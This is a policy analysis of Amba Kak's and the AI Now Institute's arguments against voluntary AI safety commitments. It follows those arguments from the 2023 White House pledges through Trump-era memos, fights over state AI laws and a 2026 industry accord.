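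Several of these experts shared Kak's doubts about the details. Fist wanted companies to prove they had met each commitment. Scharre found a "gaping hole" in the promise to release model weights "only when intended", because anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards. He noted that an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 had appeared within a day of its release. Ee and O'Brien observed that the commitments did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model. Kak made a similar point about consequences four months later.

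Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would lead to regulation or hinder it. Three months later, the 2023 executive order required the largest developers to report on two of the same subjects, red-team tests and the security of model weights. The commitments may not have caused this requirement, but they clearly did not prevent it. The requirement ended when the order was revoked in January 2025, though nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

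### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. Average scores for each commitment varied almost as widely.

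| Commitment | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The figure for weight security is uncertain, because the abstract gives 17%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the detailed scores. Weight security is the weakest area with either figure. The top score is also inflated, because companies that made no audio or image models got credit for marking their output. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

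A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a sensible company will not describe all its defences against theft. The scoring also involved some judgement. Two people rated each company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team then discussed the rest.

A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments worked, because the scores don't show what the companies would have done without them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have wanted to advertise that anyway. The early signatories did much better than those that joined in September 2023, averaging 69% against 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because the early group's usual business practices were closer to the commitments.

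The scores support Kak's objection that the commitments lacked accountability, since the public still could not check whether companies had kept many of them more than a year later. Her complaint about "research" also holds up, because Wang and colleagues found the wording on privacy and child protection so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step, even when the same company was also doing something that worked against those goals.

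Her claim that promises are fragile has stronger evidence behind it, although that evidence concerns different promises. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges in their own safety policies to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some had made these pledges depend on what competitors did. This is the conflict with business goals that Kak described in 2023. The same four companies and xAI published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that the law prompted changes that goodwill had not. The reviewers still found that these policies did not provide enough independent audits or measurable limits.

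Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, so the institute is not a neutral judge. Mistral, which received a failing grade, replied that the index penalized open models and that a few companies should not decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone else. Kak had said something similar about the White House talks, though she would hardly have accepted it as a reason for less regulation.

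### Do frontier risks crowd out present harms?

Whether companies keep their promises is a separate question from whether governments should worry so much about frontier models. Kak told The Atlantic that talk of "futuristic risks" was distracting people from what really scared the companies, "Regulation today," according to *AI isn't omnipotent, it's janky*, AI Now Institute's page about the interview. Her remark could mean that ordinary people lose interest in present harms, that governments do, or that companies use distant dangers to delay rules.

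Only the first has had a good experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential risk items rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

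This is good evidence about readers, but Kak was mainly worried about ministers and company executives. A few headlines cannot show how a government chooses which bill to draft or which team to fund. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, looked at the wider record and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

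The Biden administration addressed both frontier models and government AI that affected people's rights in the same week. OMB published its draft rules on the latter on the first day of the British summit, two days after Biden signed the reporting requirement for frontier models. The summit itself was narrower, and Kak's criticism fits it better than it fits the White House.

The claim that companies use distant risks to delay regulation is harder to test, because it depends on motives. "Zero Trust" also made this claim, and accused industry leaders of warning about extinction in public while lobbying against accountability in private. But it did not dismiss the warnings. It argued that if the stakes were as high as the companies said, nobody should rely on the companies' goodwill. This argument is better than the charge of distraction because it holds whether or not the warnings are sincere.

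The case for frontier rules has also become much stronger since Kak spoke. In 2023, the CNAS researchers could say only that AI coding tools might help attackers find weaknesses in software. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though a less clear gain in finding them. That kind of risk can no longer accurately be called futuristic. An attack on a hospital's computers would also hurt the people Kak wanted safety policy to protect.

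A government can want a model like Mythos tested before release without believing that AI will cause human extinction. Mythos is not evidence for that claim, and AI Now still treats it separately from other safety concerns. In a November 2026 interview listed in AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos supports the case for voluntary action, because the company acted without waiting for a law. But it also left a private company to decide who could use a powerful hacking tool. Kak's rule that companies must deal with risks before a wide release would have applied to Mythos as much as to a hiring algorithm.

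## How her response to the Trump administration compares

Kak's complaint that Biden asked too little of AI companies was the opposite of President Trump's. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed a second order, in which he described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", made American "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy, and gave OMB sixty days to revise its rules for agencies. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", a remark quoted in Steptoe's *The Trump Administration's AI Agenda*.

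### Government use and purchasing

OMB replaced Young's memo with memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The new memo kept a surprising amount of the old one, given the language of the January order. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two texts in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found more continuity than change. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memo, so she has some interest in showing that the work lasted, but readers can check the comparison because the article quotes both memos at length.

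| | Biden memo, M-24-10 | Trump memo, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category with largely the same coverage |
| Uses presumed to carry high risk | Include election infrastructure and many systems in education | Omit both |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | Required | Required |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision, and a way to opt out | Required, with exceptions | No such duty |
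| Discrimination | Agencies must reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and losses of equity | Agencies must look for possible breaches of civil rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations" |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer oversees them | The same |
| Systems that fail the requirements | The agency must stop using them | The same |

Civil rights groups also noticed the continuity. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the new guidance kept "several critical safeguards", and its lawyer Cody Venzke welcomed the requirement to stop using AI that was not up to the task. But the ACLU objected to the loss of express notice. Without it, the appeals that OMB kept are weaker, because people who don't know that software helped decide their case are less likely to challenge the decision. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, was more critical. In *New Trump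 Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen called the memo strong in some areas but thought its silence on explicit civil rights enforcement could allow harmful systems.

AI Now's two main objections to Biden's draft apply at least as well to Trump's memo. Chief AI officers still handle the waivers. Trump's memo also replaces Young's test of whether AI was better suited than the alternatives with a comparison to existing agency processes. Friedler and Selbst could not tell whether OMB meant to relax the test or was just cutting words, since the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. Read literally, the new memo requires an agency to show only that AI is better than its existing process, even if a simpler reform would be better than both.

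Another of Trump's 2025 orders changed discrimination policy more than the memo did. It rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. Friedler and Selbst consider this theory much more important for algorithms than intentional discrimination. In October 2023, Kak had told Congress that agencies were already applying existing law to algorithmic discrimination. The statutes remained in place in 2025, but the officials enforcing them read them much more narrowly. This is a weakness in relying on existing law, and one reason to want the more specific statutes she was also requesting.

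The memo's survival also gives her argument some support. Congress had ordered OMB to write guidance on government AI in 2020 and again in 2022, so Trump could replace the guidance but not drop it. The reporting duty for frontier models depended on Biden's order and ended when Trump revoked it. But Congress had not written the detailed testing rules, and Friedler and Selbst also attribute the memo's survival to officials who had served in more than one administration and to the agencies' practical need for instructions.

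OMB made deeper cuts to the rules on buying AI. Goodman (2025), in *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, argued that Biden had used the government's purchasing power to push the whole market towards safer products, and that Trump had nearly abandoned the idea. Vendors no longer had to follow NIST's risk framework or mark synthetic content. Goodman also wrote that the testing requirements were gone, but those for high-impact systems survived because the purchasing memo requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices.

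On one point OMB moved closer to what AI Now had wanted. Goodman found that the new purchasing memo went further than Biden's in protecting agencies from dependence on a single vendor, by favouring open-weight models, open interfaces and portable systems. AI Now had asked for mandatory interoperability in 2023. Kak does not appear to have commented publicly on either of the 2025 memos, so it is unclear whether she would have welcomed this part as she did the competition language in Biden's draft.

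### Company influence

Trump released his AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he also signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, finance exports of technology and end the promotion of diversity, equity and inclusion through AI models used by the government. He called the industry "a beautiful baby" that the country must not stop with "foolish rules".

More than 90 organisations, including labour unions, environmental justice groups and consumer organisations, had launched a rival *People's AI Action Plan* the day before. They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". The AI Now Institute helped organise the effort. In a joint statement, Kak and Myers West said the White House plan was "written by Big Tech interests" who wanted AI "used on us, not by us".

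Kak herself said on a press call that day that the coalition expected the plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", according to AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. This was a prediction, since the White House had not yet released the plan. The joint statement is worded as fact, but its published text offers no evidence about who drafted what.

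Better evidence of the companies' influence came later and concerns a different document, an executive order on AI. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that they had persuaded him even though much of his own movement favoured regulating AI. But the companies did not get everything they wanted, so "written by Big Tech" is a poor description of the policy by the summer of 2026. A month after Fortune's report, The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that AI executives who had supported deregulation were asking for formal rules. The government had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model, and executives considered this improvised approach worse than anything Biden had proposed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the White House as opposing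 regulation in principle but intervening case by case without clear rules.

Kak's suspicion of industry influence predates her response to the Trump administration. In 2024, she and Myers West called the Democratic-led Senate's forums "industry-dominated", though that is a milder charge than saying that companies wrote the plan.

On the press call, Kak also challenged the administration's main argument for light regulation. Whenever the public asked about jobs, air, water or children, she said, officials would answer, "But what about China?" She told Americans to reject the claim that the industry was overregulated and to defend "baseline protections for the public". Her complaint that politicians use China to end the conversation is fair, but it does not show that regulation would leave America's lead intact.

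Whether regulation would help China probably depends on the rule. Telling people that software denied them a benefit seems unlikely to do so. A strict limit on training data might slow American developers, and so might the proposal by AI Now and its allies to separate cloud companies from AI development. Trump's government restricted Anthropic's exports in 2026, so it too accepts that some risks justify holding back an American company, although Trump still describes the AI race as having a winner, a loser and no "second place".

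### The FTC and competition

The Trump White House gave the FTC a very different signal from the one Kak had praised at the British summit. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommended reviewing the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seeking to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden. The order against Amazon over children's voice recordings, which Kak had used as an example in 2023, fell within that review, although the plan did not single it out.

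Neither Biden's encouragement nor Trump's review changed the FTC's statutory authority. But Kak had seen the agency as the clearest proof that the government could act without waiting for an AI law, and that argument is much weaker if the FTC is reconsidering its own cases.

She kept asking for action on competition, but took the request to the United Nations. In a speech there on 25 September 2025, Kak (2025) called for a globally coordinated effort to correct distortions in the AI market, so that firms controlling essential resources could not act as "kingmakers" and shut out rivals. She did not mention the FTC or any other American regulator.

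### The fight over state laws

State law played a small part in Kak's responses to Biden, mostly as a source of good examples such as Illinois's biometric privacy act. It became much more important in May 2025, when House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte defended the proposal by citing the patchwork of conflicting rules companies faced.

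Kak told The Intercept, in *Trump's Big, Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry* (2025), that the patchwork of state AI laws was less daunting than claimed. According to the AI Now Institute's excerpt of her comments, the most sweeping laws, in California and Colorado, mostly dealt with transparency about when companies were using AI, while other states had targeted the worst abuses, such as political deepfakes, AI "revenge porn" and health insurers' use of AI.

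This understates Colorado's law. As passed in 2024, it also required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a heavier duty than disclosure. Her argument also has a weakness, because the narrower the state laws are, the less the public loses if Congress blocks them.

She had made a stronger point two weeks earlier about laws not written with AI in mind. In *Californians would lose AI protections under bill advancing in Congress* (2025), which the AI Now Institute excerpted, she accepted that one of the bill's exceptions could reasonably allow California to keep enforcing its privacy law. But she warned that "we can't count on" the courts to agree, because the moratorium was so sweeping. She regarded privacy law as one of the best ways to restrain AI companies, so even a small doubt about whether California could enforce it mattered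 to her.

The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Because a president cannot repeal state laws himself, Trump then issued an executive order that used lawsuits and funding conditions to discourage state AI laws. NYU Stern's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* criticized him for trying to disable the existing guardrails without offering a replacement, but conceded his point about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. At least 38 states had passed AI legislation by late 2025, and small companies have fewer lawyers to review it than large ones like Google.

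In 2023, Kak held up the American Data Privacy and Protection Act as a model, though it would have replaced many state privacy laws with a national law that included data minimization. The moratorium offered no such replacement, so her opposition to it is consistent with accepting preemption on better terms.

### Another voluntary agreement

Kak renewed her case against voluntary action shortly before the White House tried it again. CNBC quoted her on 15 September 2026 in *Trump's opposition to AI rules undercuts industry's calls for a slowdown*, when some AI executives were warning about their own technology and asking for a slower pace. According to the AI Now Institute, she wanted "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job". She was applying her 2023 position to companies that now said they wanted restraint.

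Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. The text left open turning these steps into law "over time", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it stated no consequences for a company that ignored it.

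The accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, since it requires an outsider to look at every company's controls. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after companies had disclosed hacking incidents. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies could still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

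The timetable adds to that concern. On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, about a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In their 2023 report, Kak and Myers West had objected to introducing audits before standards.

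That applies her earlier argument to the accord, which she may see differently. The AI Now Institute's press archive for 8 October to 10 November 2026 lists no comment from her on it, only a 15 October interview about technology monopolies and regulation in general. Two of her colleagues have been more specific about self-regulation, though neither was speaking about the accord. Heidy Khlaaf argued in Nature, a week before the signing, that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. In August, Aya Ibrahim criticized the government's separate framework for reviewing the security risks of AI models. She told the AI Now Institute's readers that outsiders could not judge the benchmarks because neither the framework nor the evaluations were public.

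Meanwhile, three states have passed binding laws for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and goes further on audits, requiring annual independent ones from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

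Illinois's law comes closest to the independent evaluation that Kak asked Congress for in 2023, though requiring an audit does not by itself make a company fix what the auditor finds. The same press archive lists no comment from her on any of the three laws, and she made her remarks about California in May 2025, before SB 53 passed.

### What is new in her argument

AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, published in 2025, continued the argument of Kak's 2023 report with Myers West. Within it, she has given increasing weight to the companies' finances. At the UN, she said that enormous spending, no clear path to profit and the rush to market gave firms "every incentive" to exaggerate benefits and play down risks. She concluded that governments could not let them go on "grading their own homework" or choose the measures others would judge them by.

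The remedies she proposes have also broadened. At the UN she called for redistributive taxes and public investment in AI development that is accountable to communities. She also warned governments not to let the pursuit of national independence in AI turn into patronage for domestic companies. By October 2026 she was describing a "slow bailout" of AI companies at public expense. Trump's policies can explain why she turned to the states and the UN, but they explain the change in her remedies less well, because she had already raised concerns about the companies' finances in her Senate testimony in July 2024, under Biden.
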